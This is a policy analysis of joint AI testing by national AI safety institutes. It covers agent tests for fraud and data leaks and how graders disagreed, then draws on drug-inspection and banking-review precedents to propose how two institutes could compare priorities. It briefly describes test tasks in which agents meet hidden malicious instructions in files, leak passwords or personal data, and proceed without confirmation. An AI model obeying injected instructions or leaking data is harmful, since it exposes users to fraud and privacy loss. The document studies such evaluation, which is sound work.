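
### Testing agents for fraud and data leaks

The same nine members published the third exercise in July 2025. One strand tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for actions such as sending email or transferring money.

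The tasks covered three situations. In the first, the user openly asked for something malicious, such as a fake passport. In the second, the user made a harmless request, but the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in, for example, a file it had to read. In the third, the user made a harmless request that could go wrong if the agent was careless, such as publishing a set of posts when one of them contained a password.

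Depending on the language, one agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks and the other between 14% and 35%. Human graders disagreed with one judge model on 15% to 36% of tasks and with the other on 23% to 41%. These disagreement rates averaged about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI. The judge models were usually more lenient than the humans. For instance, if an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished the task.

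Human graders also read some tasks differently, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it first. This could reverse the grade, because the rules required an agent to refuse malicious tasks outright but failed it for refusing harmless ones. An agent that sent the data would pass if an institute regarded this as ordinary medical care, but fail if the institute regarded the request as a privacy violation. An agent that refused would get the opposite grade in each case.

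Graders also differed over whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Seah and colleagues do not say which institutes took which view. These disagreements could reflect different values, such as the weight a country gives to medical privacy. If ten of the 156 tasks were similarly ambiguous, two institutes could report pass rates more than six percentage points apart for identical behaviour.

### Why the pass rates do not isolate the institutes

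Each institute mainly graded results in its own languages. Kenya graded Kiswahili and France graded French, so a difference between those results could come from the agents' language skills, the translations, the individual graders or the institutes. The published pass rates combine all four.

Canada's results show how much the language (or the individual graders) can affect scores. Canada graded both Farsi and Telugu, and the stronger agent passed 47% of the Farsi tasks but only about a third of the Telugu ones, a gap of roughly 14 points. Across all languages, the highest and lowest results were 24 points apart. Singapore also graded two languages, and the same agent passed 57% of the tasks in English and 48% in Hindi.

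Of 800 answers to one set of prompts in the second exercise, the judge model accepted 59 that Japanese graders found unacceptable and rejected none that they had accepted. In Kiswahili, it rejected some answers that Kenyan graders accepted. An analyst who treated the judge model as a common standard might conclude that the Japanese graders were stricter than the Kenyan ones.

That conclusion would be justified only if the judge model applied the same standard in both languages, and judge models often do not. In the third exercise, two agents gave a customer payment instructions as part of a suspected scam. Human graders failed the agents in both English and Telugu, but one judge model failed them only in English. In the second exercise, the judge model gave different verdicts on a story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition, depending on whether the story was in English with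 a Western name or in Farsi with an Afghan name.

#### The check on Singapore's English grades

Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English tasks. This was the only part of the strand in which several institutes judged the same behaviour in the same language, so it could have isolated differences between the institutes. But Seah and colleagues do not report how often they agreed.

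Indirect evidence comes from the appendices, where Japan and Australia each give English pass rates for both agents. According to a caption, staff of the Japanese institute did the grading behind Japan's figures. Australia's figures add up to the overall rates that Canada quotes, so they are probably the final grades. The table converts the percentages into numbers of tasks passed.

| English tasks | Total | Agent A, Japan | Agent A, Australia | Agent B, Japan | Agent B, Australia |
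|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request, fraud | 64 | 37 | 36 | 28 | 28 |
| Malicious request, data leak | 29 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden instruction, fraud | 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden instruction, data leak | 25 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless request, data leak | 25 | 17 | 18 | 7 | 3 |

At least eight of the 312 grades, or just under 3%, must have differed to produce these totals. The largest difference is in the last row, where Australia attributed agent B's low score mainly to technical failures, such as stopping halfway. The disagreement may therefore have been about how to grade such runs.

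The true rate of disagreement could be higher, because totals hide differences that cancel out. Two institutes could each grade ten tasks as passed without choosing the same ten. The checkers also started from Singapore's grades, which they may have hesitated to overturn. The figures suggest that the English grades were not wildly inconsistent, but they don't measure agreement between independent graders.

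Korea published a more detailed comparison, but between languages. It matched 239 English results with the results for the same tasks in Korean:

| | Passed in Korean | Failed in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in English | 62 | 50 |
| Failed in English | 9 | 118 |

The grades agreed in 180 cases (75%), with a kappa of 0.49. Most of the 59 mismatches were tasks that passed in English and failed in Korean. This could be because the Korean graders were stricter or because the agents behaved less safely in Korean. Korea's team noticed that the agents were more likely to ask for confirmation in English and to proceed without it in Korean, which supports the second explanation.

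If graders caused fewer than a fifth of these mismatches, as they did in the second exercise, they would have caused the mismatch in at most 11 of the 239 pairs, or about 5%. This is a rough guess, because an agent's long series of actions is harder to grade than a single answer.

### The common baseline in cybersecurity

The other strand of the third exercise tested hacking skills. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks that each required an agent to find a hidden piece of text. The American institute did not take part, but the testers used its software's version of Cybench, the harder of the two task sets.

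The three bodies began with a common baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent. They gave each model ten attempts per task, the same two programming tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. Each body then varied different settings while keeping the others constant.

The choice of task set affected success more than any of these settings. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse at high temperatures, but the report gives a different model in its results than in its summary.

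The baseline could have shown whether three institutes get the same score when they run the same test on the same model. But Seah and colleagues do not report each institute's scores, and their statistical model includes the settings but not the institute that ran the test. This matters because a search for error messages found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. If most of these faults occurred at one institute, its results would make the models look less capable.

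Even separate scores would have revealed little about the institutes' priorities or decision thresholds, because an agent either finds the hidden text or does not, leaving graders almost nothing to interpret. The institutes would have had to state what level of success would worry them, which was not part of the exercise.

### The Korea–Singapore test

The South Korean and Singaporean institutes jointly tested whether AI agents leak data during routine office work and customer service. Each institute ran the same 11 scenarios ten times with each of the same three models, for a combined 660 runs, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

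To reduce disagreement over grading, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 specific conditions for each task. They preferred factual conditions, such as whether an email contained a particular kind of password, to broad ones such as "no sensitive information was disclosed". A judge model checked the conditions. If an agent never reached the relevant step, for example because it sent no email, the condition counted as "not applicable".

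| Measure | Institute | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every safety condition | Singapore | 57% | 36% | 14% |
| | Korea | 35% | 14% | 3% |
| Applicable safety conditions met | Singapore | 84% | 70% | 64% |
| | Korea | 79% | 60% | 60% |
| Safety conditions not applicable | Singapore | 5% | 12% | 26% |
| | Korea | 16% | 18% | 82% |

The Singaporean and Korean institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Korea reported much lower rates of fully safe runs. A government that required half of all runs to be fully safe would have approved model A on Singapore's figures and rejected it on Korea's. The Basel Committee found a similar pattern when banks assessed the same borrowers.

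Part of the gap comes from the measure, because a run fails if the agent breaks even one condition. If a run has four independent conditions and an agent meets each 84% of the time, it will meet all four in 50% of runs (0.84⁴). An agent that meets each 79% of the time will meet all four in 39% of runs. A difference of 5 points per condition therefore becomes 11 points per run, about half the actual gap for model A.

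Singapore AISI attributed the differences to the set-up of the exercise and to the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. The two systems also counted an agent's turns differently. Both stopped a run when it reached a limit, which happened in 41 of Korea's runs for model C and 13 of Singapore's.

The evidence on human graders is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. Each institute checked a tenth of its own runs by hand, and at both, the human graders disagreed with the judge model on 18% of safety conditions. The same rate does not prove that they applied the same standards, because one institute could have found the judge model too strict and the other too lenient.

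The institutes could separate the effect of the test set-up from the effect of the graders by grading each other's records. Suppose, with invented figures, that Korean graders found 54% of Singapore's runs with model A fully safe, close to Singapore's own 57%, and Singaporean graders found 37% of Korea's runs fully safe, close to Korea's own 35%. Changing the set-up would then change the result by about 20 points, whichever institute did the grading, while changing the graders would change it by only two or three.

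The full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026. It covers 12 tasks and five kinds of mistake, including sharing more data than a task requires and accessing data that the agent should not. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios.

The test is good evidence that Korea and Singapore both consider data leaks worth studying. They had found in the Network's third exercise that agents mishandled sensitive data even during harmless tasks, and they chose to spend more staff time on the problem when they needed only each other's agreement. The test does not show that either country ranks leaks above other risks, since continuing earlier work also takes fewer resources than starting on a new subject.

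### The July 2026 guide

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published Network-wide exercise after the one on agents. The members instead produced their guide to automated evaluation. It reflects lessons from the exercises: evaluators should run multiple trials, compare judge models with human graders on a representative sample, and consider using several judge models and calculating how far they agree.

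The guide contains no instruction for institutes to compare their human graders with one another. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of agents, the subjects of the second and third exercises, so the members do not yet have common guidance for much of what they practised together. But under the guide, evaluators should keep complete records of what the tested model and the judge model did, which a partner could use to regrade a test without repeating it.

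Agreement on the guide may partly reflect American influence. NIST (2026) wrote that the consensus behind it reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and the guide builds on a NIST draft.

NAAIMES also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score. The same preference could affect which risks institutes test together.

### The choice of subjects

The published tests concentrate on a narrow set of risks. (The last row is the assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.)

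| Test | Participants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, 2024 | Britain, United States | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| Second exercise, multilingual strand | Nine members | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks |
| Third exercise | Nine members | Data leaks, fraud, hacking |
| Data-leak test, 2026 | Korea, Singapore | Data leaks |
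| Kimi K3, 2026 | Britain, United States | Hacking |

Neither of the Network's two larger exercises tested for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, although both risks appear in Britain's research agenda and among the four that the EU's code of practice makes compulsory. This may be because the members as a group care more about fraud and data leaks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the subjects of the third exercise as "two priority risk areas". Seah and colleagues add that criminals already use AI for phishing, and that personal assistants and customer service agents must handle private information.

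Shared priorities could well explain why the exercises tested hacking, which the British, American and EU institutes all name as a major risk. They are a poor explanation for the 100 prompts on intellectual property in the second exercise, since none of the eight institutes with published priorities lists it as a risk. Biological weapons would have been a much stronger candidate if the exercises had followed the members' lists.

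The availability of ready-made tests explains more about which risks were tested. The organisers of the second exercise took most of their prompts from public datasets, including one from the industry group MLCommons that had a section on intellectual property. For the third, they found so few tests for agents that they had to adapt questions written for chatbots. But availability can't explain everything either, because the MLCommons benchmark also has a category for indiscriminate weapons, including chemical and biological ones, which the organisers did not use.

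The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to leave out biological weapons. The second exercise had more than 40 named contributors, and its organisers posted the datasets online. Canada's team translated prompts with Microsoft's online translator and, in the third exercise, with Google's. Few governments would handle detailed questions about pathogens this way. Britain and the United States tested AI on biology together in 2024, but only two governments and the developer had to trust one another.

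Secrecy is a weaker explanation for how the institutes handled loss of control, since a test of whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop need not contain dangerous information. Such tests were probably harder to agree on, because the institutes would have had to decide which behaviour counts as loss of control, and some members do not name it as a risk at all. By contrast, fraud is a crime in every member country, and even an institute with few specialists could contribute by translating tasks and grading answers in its own language.

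The purpose of the exercises also made agreement easier. UK AISI said the third exercise aimed mainly to understand methods rather than examine results. Fraud suited that aim as well as any other subject that produced varied behaviour in several languages, so a member that ranked biological weapons first could have joined without changing its priorities.

The topics of the Network's exercises are therefore better evidence of what members could agree to test in public than of which risks they consider most serious. A prospective partner would learn more about each institute's priorities from its first proposal, made before anyone knew what the others wanted or which datasets were available. The published reports include no such proposals.

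## Checking a partner before joint work

The institutes have not published their first proposals for joint tests, so a prospective partner has to investigate their priorities itself. Medicines regulators in the United States and the EU investigated each other before they began to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Their 1998 agreement never fully took effect, but a new version in 2017 succeeded.

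### The 1998 inspection agreement

Inspectors visit drug factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, the methods and controls that keep every batch of a medicine at the right strength and purity. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record. In 1998 the two sides agreed to recognise each other's inspections, but first they had to establish that their inspection systems were equivalent. They allowed three years for this, starting in December 1998.

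GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers the first eight months. The FDA had to assess the authorities of 15 EU countries against about 30 criteria, such as staff training, the power to take samples and safeguards against conflicts of interest. It planned to read each country's laws and procedures, then visit to check whether the authority followed them. But it had not decided how to apply the criteria, or which features of its own system a foreign one had to share. FDA officials expected the assessment teams to work this out while assessing the first few countries. GAO thought the plan should explain this in advance so the FDA would judge every country consistently.

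The FDA and the EU also defined good manufacturing practice differently, and in June 1999 they agreed to keep both definitions. The FDA expected the assessments and the first year of operation to take about $10 million and 125 staff-years. Under the *U.S. - EC MRA Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices Annex* (1998), the authorities would carry out their assessment programmes "as deemed necessary", which left them free to decide how much to do.

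Both the FDA and the EMA write that the 1998 arrangement was "never fully implemented", but neither gives a reason. GAO's report covers too short a period to establish the reason. The most likely explanation is that the FDA had agreed to judge 15 countries before it had a method for doing so.

### The 2017 agreement

The FDA and its EU counterparts did much of the preparation before they signed a new text on recognizing each other's inspections. A 2012 law allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them. From 2014 the EU let FDA staff observe the audits in which European inspectorates check one another. These audits use 78 indicators, most of them from an international inspection scheme that the FDA also belongs to. By March 2017 the FDA had observed 14 audits, including one in which Norway and Britain audited a Swedish inspectorate,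 according to BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other’s GMP Inspections* (2017).

The new text is USTR's *Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* (USTR is the Office of the US Trade Representative). It has seven criteria. An authority must:

- have the legal power to inspect factories
- manage conflicts of interest
- evaluate risks and reduce them
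- oversee the factories in its territory
- have enough resources and use them
- employ trained inspectors
- be able to protect the public from poor-quality drugs

An authority can meet these criteria without using the same procedures as the FDA.

The FDA assessed each EU country separately. The country's authority sent the FDA an audit report, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, four inspection reports, its written procedures, its inspectors' training records and a list of its factories. The FDA had to decide within 70 days of receiving the English translation. The EU audited the FDA and compared the two sides' legal requirements. In mid-2017, the EU concluded that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own.

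Under the agreement, the FDA also had to complete eight assessments by 1 November 2017, or the main provisions would not take effect. The agreement would end if the FDA had not completed all 28 by 15 July 2019, provided the countries had sent their documents on time.

BioPharm International (2017) reported that recognition took effect on 1 November 2017 with Austria, Britain, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain and Sweden. The dates in the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) indicate that the FDA also met each later deadline. It recognised the last country, Slovakia, four days before the agreement would have ended.

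Abdoo, an FDA official, reports in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019) that by December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. The EU had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA 14 at the EU's. These figures show that the regulators used the agreement, but not whether medicines became safer. Abdoo also cites a review by the US National Academies that found surprisingly little data on the successes and problems of such agreements.

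Recognition covers only the facts in an inspection report. If a French inspector finds contamination, the FDA can rely on that finding and decide for itself what to do. European authorities usually issue a statement of non-compliance, which bars the factory's products from sale in the EU, while the FDA usually sends a warning letter, which is only advisory. Either side can reject a report if it gives reasons, carry out its own inspection in exceptional cases, or suspend recognition of an authority. To keep its recognition, a European authority must undergo an audit every five to six years.

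### Why the second attempt worked

Several things changed between 1998 and 2017, so it is hard to know which mattered most. A better explanation than the shorter list of criteria is that the FDA had learned how to judge the European authorities before it promised to do so. The FDA's *Mutual Recognition promises new framework for pharmaceutical inspections* describes the amended agreement as the result of nearly three years of cooperation. The shorter list was probably not the main reason, because the FDA still applied it through audits with 78 indicators.

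The deadlines probably helped too. The threat to end the agreement applied only to the assessments for human medicines, which the FDA finished on time. The two sides were to consider adding veterinary medicines by July 2019, but recognition for these began only in May 2023, and the FDA finished the last assessment in May 2026. They were to consider human vaccines by July 2022 but had not decided by June 2026. The pandemic disrupted regulators' work and may account for some of this delay.

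AI institutes could use a similar check to assess whether a partner tests competently. It would not show whether they share the same priorities. The medicines regulators already agreed on the purpose of a factory inspection, so their check did not need to test for this. An AI institute could meet equivalents of all seven criteria and still want to study a different danger from its partner.

### The Basel Committee's reviews of national rules

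The Basel Committee's reviews of its members' banking rules have to deal with deliberate differences as well as mistakes. Since 2012, experts from other members have compared each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel standards and graded them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" overall. Of the 14 parts, eight were compliant, four were largely compliant, and the one on banks' own credit-risk models was materially non-compliant. The remaining part, graded non-compliant, exempted some derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) from a capital charge for the risk that the other party's credit weakens. On the same day, the Committee gave the United States a better overall grade, "largely compliant" (*Assessment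 of Basel capital regulations in the United States*).

The European Commission replied in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014). It called the reviews a "welcome contribution" but disputed parts of the result. It argued that some differences were matters of interpretation and that the Basel Committee's methods might exaggerate others. It also pointed out that the Committee had itself decided to revise the charge on derivatives.

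One of the main differences was deliberate. EU legislators had reduced the capital that banks needed for loans to small and medium-sized businesses because they feared that the new standards would restrict credit and slow growth. Explaining the Basel standard further would not have removed this difference, since the legislators understood the rule but gave more weight to credit and growth. An AI institute should look for the same kind of deliberate difference in a partner.

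Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), a jurisdiction first assesses itself. An independent team checks its answers and discusses the findings with it, and a separate team reviews the draft report. The grades stay confidential until the Committee approves them. The jurisdiction can improve its grade by changing its rules before a cut-off date, which suits the Committee's aim of getting members to adopt the standards. Institutes that want to measure how much their priorities differ should keep the original answers, even if a partner later revises them.

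The reviews cover the written rules but not how supervisors apply them. A review of two AI institutes' mandates would have the same weakness, so the institutes would also need to compare their decisions and spending.

### A procedure for two institutes

Two institutes could combine these precedents with methods that researchers already use in surveys and same-case tests, though the combined procedure would be untested. Neither NAAIMES's guide nor the published reports of the Network's joint exercises include a comparison of priorities. Adan and colleagues recorded who designed and ran each exercise, but not how the members ranked risks. Some institutes may have compared their priorities privately.

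INESIA's 2026 advice, as UK AISI summarises it, is a good place to start. Before the institutes discuss a project, each should write down what decision the test would inform, for whom, and which results would change its next step. If neither can name such a result, they don't need the test, however similar their priorities are.

The institutes should then agree on a short list of risks, define each one, and decide whether the points they allocate stand for their whole workforce or only for new posts. After that, they could follow five steps:

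1. **Give sealed answers.** About ten people at each institute divide 100 points among the risks, once by their own priorities and once as they expect their institute to divide them. The director adds an official allocation and the test result at which the institute would call for new safeguards. Neither institute sees the other's answers until both have submitted theirs.
2. **Grade the same cases separately.** Both institutes receive identical records of about 20 tests, including some with results close to their thresholds. They judge each case in writing before they discuss it, and judge a few again several weeks later to check their own consistency.
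3. **Compare the answers with spending.** Each institute works out what share of staff time and new money went to each risk over the past year, and explains any large difference from its official allocation.
4. **Hold one anonymous round.** Staff see everyone's allocations and reasons without names. They clear up differences of definition and may then revise their answers. An analyst keeps both sets.
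5. **Choose for each risk.** The institutes work on it jointly, leave it to one of them, or hold off.

A trusted third party could hold the sealed answers. Britain might do this for other members because it coordinates the Network, but someone else would have to hold them when Britain is one of the partners.

The anonymous round comes after the grading because discussion could otherwise influence the grades. One round should be enough to find most misunderstandings.

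### Applying it to Institutes A and B

The table uses the invented institutes from the earlier calculation as an example and treats their figures as the official allocations. The shared minimum for each risk is the smaller of the two institutes' figures. The last column converts it into a number of people, assuming each institute has 25 staff.

| Risk | A | B | Shared minimum | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
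| Cyber misuse | 35 | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 25 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Fraud and data leakage | 12 | 38 | 12 | 3 |
| Failures across languages | 8 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

The shared minimums add up to 60, which is 100 minus the 40-point gap between the institutes. Cyber misuse is the first candidate for joint work because it has the highest minimum. If a project needed three people from each institute, B would still have about three others working on cyber misuse. A joint fraud project of the same size would take all three of A's fraud specialists.

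The institutes could divide the other risks between them. A would lead on biological and chemical weapons and on loss of control, and B would lead on fraud and languages. Each would send its findings to the other, as the medicines regulators do. This division is worthwhile only if the separate grading shows that each can rely on the other's results.

The later steps could change the plan. If B's records showed it spent only 8% of its staff time on cyber misuse, the minimum in practice would be 8, and fraud would become the first candidate. If B had a good explanation, such as a cyber team it was still recruiting, the partners could wait until the team was in place.

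The anonymous round might instead bring the institutes closer. If B had counted ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) as fraud, it might move eight points from fraud to cyber misuse. The gap would then fall from 40 to 32 even though B's priorities had not changed.

A high shared minimum does not by itself justify a joint project. In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed that the Network choose work that is urgent, suits the institutes' skills and benefits from collaboration. If A and B already have strong cyber teams and access to the same models, they may learn little more by working together than by exchanging reports.

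The institutes also need to compare their decision thresholds. If institute A's threshold on a hacking test were 30% and institute B's were 50%, they could still run the test together and publish one set of results, but a score of 40% would lead them to give developers different advice. An American and a European regulator can likewise accept the same inspection report and respond differently. The institutes should decide beforehand whether to publish separate conclusions.

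INESIA's questions make the cyber project more specific. Institute A might use the result to decide whether to ask a developer for stronger safeguards, and Institute B to decide whether to warn banks. They could begin with 20 tasks instead of several hundred. If the model completed none, they might stop there, but only after trying reasonable ways to improve its performance. NAAIMES warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if they do not draw out its abilities well.

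### Objections

#### Some priorities are secret

An institute may be unable to tell a partner how much it works on biological weapons, especially if intelligence agencies are involved. Adan and colleagues thought it might be best to share methods for testing national security risks only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. But they also listed an institute's aims among the kinds of information that carry little risk. The procedure requires percentages for broad categories, not details of any test. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has recommended a similar division for publications, in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data.

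A third party could give the institutes only the shared minimums, but these would still reveal some exact allocations. A would see that the minimums for cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control were lower than its own figures, so they must be B's. It could also work out that B had given its remaining 60 points to fraud and languages. If that reveals too much, the third party could name only the risk with the highest minimum. Institutes that cannot accept even this should not start with a joint project on a sensitive risk.

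#### Institutes may answer strategically

Sealing the answers stops one institute from copying the other, but it doesn't stop either from exaggerating. If B wanted A's help with fraud, it could report 10, 5, 3, 60 and 22 instead of its true allocation. Fraud would then have the highest shared minimum, 12, and would move ahead of cyber misuse.

B would gain little from this. A would still offer only the 12 points it had already assigned to fraud, and B would lose a joint project on the risk it ranks second. Comparing B's answers with its spending would probably expose the exaggeration, since its records would show about a quarter of its staff working on cyber misuse. Strategic answers are harder to detect at a new institute, which has no spending record to check.

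#### The check may cost too much

The FDA originally estimated 125 staff-years of work, which would be impossible for an institute with 25 people, and a Basel review takes about a year. Two institutes need much less time because they are choosing a project rather than approving a whole system of regulation. As a rough estimate, each institute might need ten people for one day on the two rounds of allocations, three graders for four days on the cases, and an analyst for two weeks on the spending records and calculations. That is 32 person-days per institute, or 64 in total.

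A project that occupies four people for six months takes about 440 working days, so the check would add about 15%. The extra time is reasonable if there is a serious chance that one partner would abandon the project, but not for a two-week test. For a short test, the institutes could use only the sealed allocations, which would take about five working days at each institute.

#### The partner may take offence

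The Basel Committee's experience suggests this is a real risk. Its preliminary review of the EU's draft rules, published in 2012, "touched a raw nerve", according to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*. After the 2014 review, the think tank Bruegel published *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

Institutes can avoid much of the offence a check may cause by not giving grades, keeping the results private, and making the check mutual, as the FDA and the EU did. The EU has continued to take part in the Basel reviews despite its grade, and the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* lists new reviews of the EU and the United States for 2027. Small institutes may still feel they cannot refuse a request from a large one, so the large institute should offer its own figures first, in sealed form.

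#### Priorities change with governments

Rost found that the British institute's mandate had shifted twice in 15 months. A comparison of priorities could therefore be out of date before a long project ended. Some of the institute's work changed less than its mandate, which is another reason to look at staff time as well as statements. Governments can also interrupt joint work without changing their priorities, as in the 2026 dispute over access to models.

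Partners should date their answers and repeat the allocations every year, and also after an election or a new ministerial instruction. Drug inspectorates go five or six years between audits, which would be far too long here. Partners could also divide a two-year project into six-month stages, each with a result that would be useful even if one partner then left.

#### Joint work may itself create alignment

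Two examples give some support to the view that institutes should begin working together and let their priorities converge. FDA staff came to trust European inspectorates partly by observing their audits, and South Korea and Singapore chose to study data leaks together after encountering the problem in a Network exercise. But the FDA observed the audits before it relied on the inspections, and South Korea and Singapore may have shared an interest in data leaks from the start. Neither example includes a measure of priorities before and after the work.

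Two institutes, A and B, could run a small project to test whether working together brings their priorities closer. They would make sealed allocations before the project began and again a year later, and a third institute, C, would do the same without taking part. If the gap between A and B fell from 40 points to 30 while each one's gap with C stayed the same, the project might have caused the change. If all three gaps fell by ten points, a more likely cause would be something that affected all three institutes, such as a major cyberattack.
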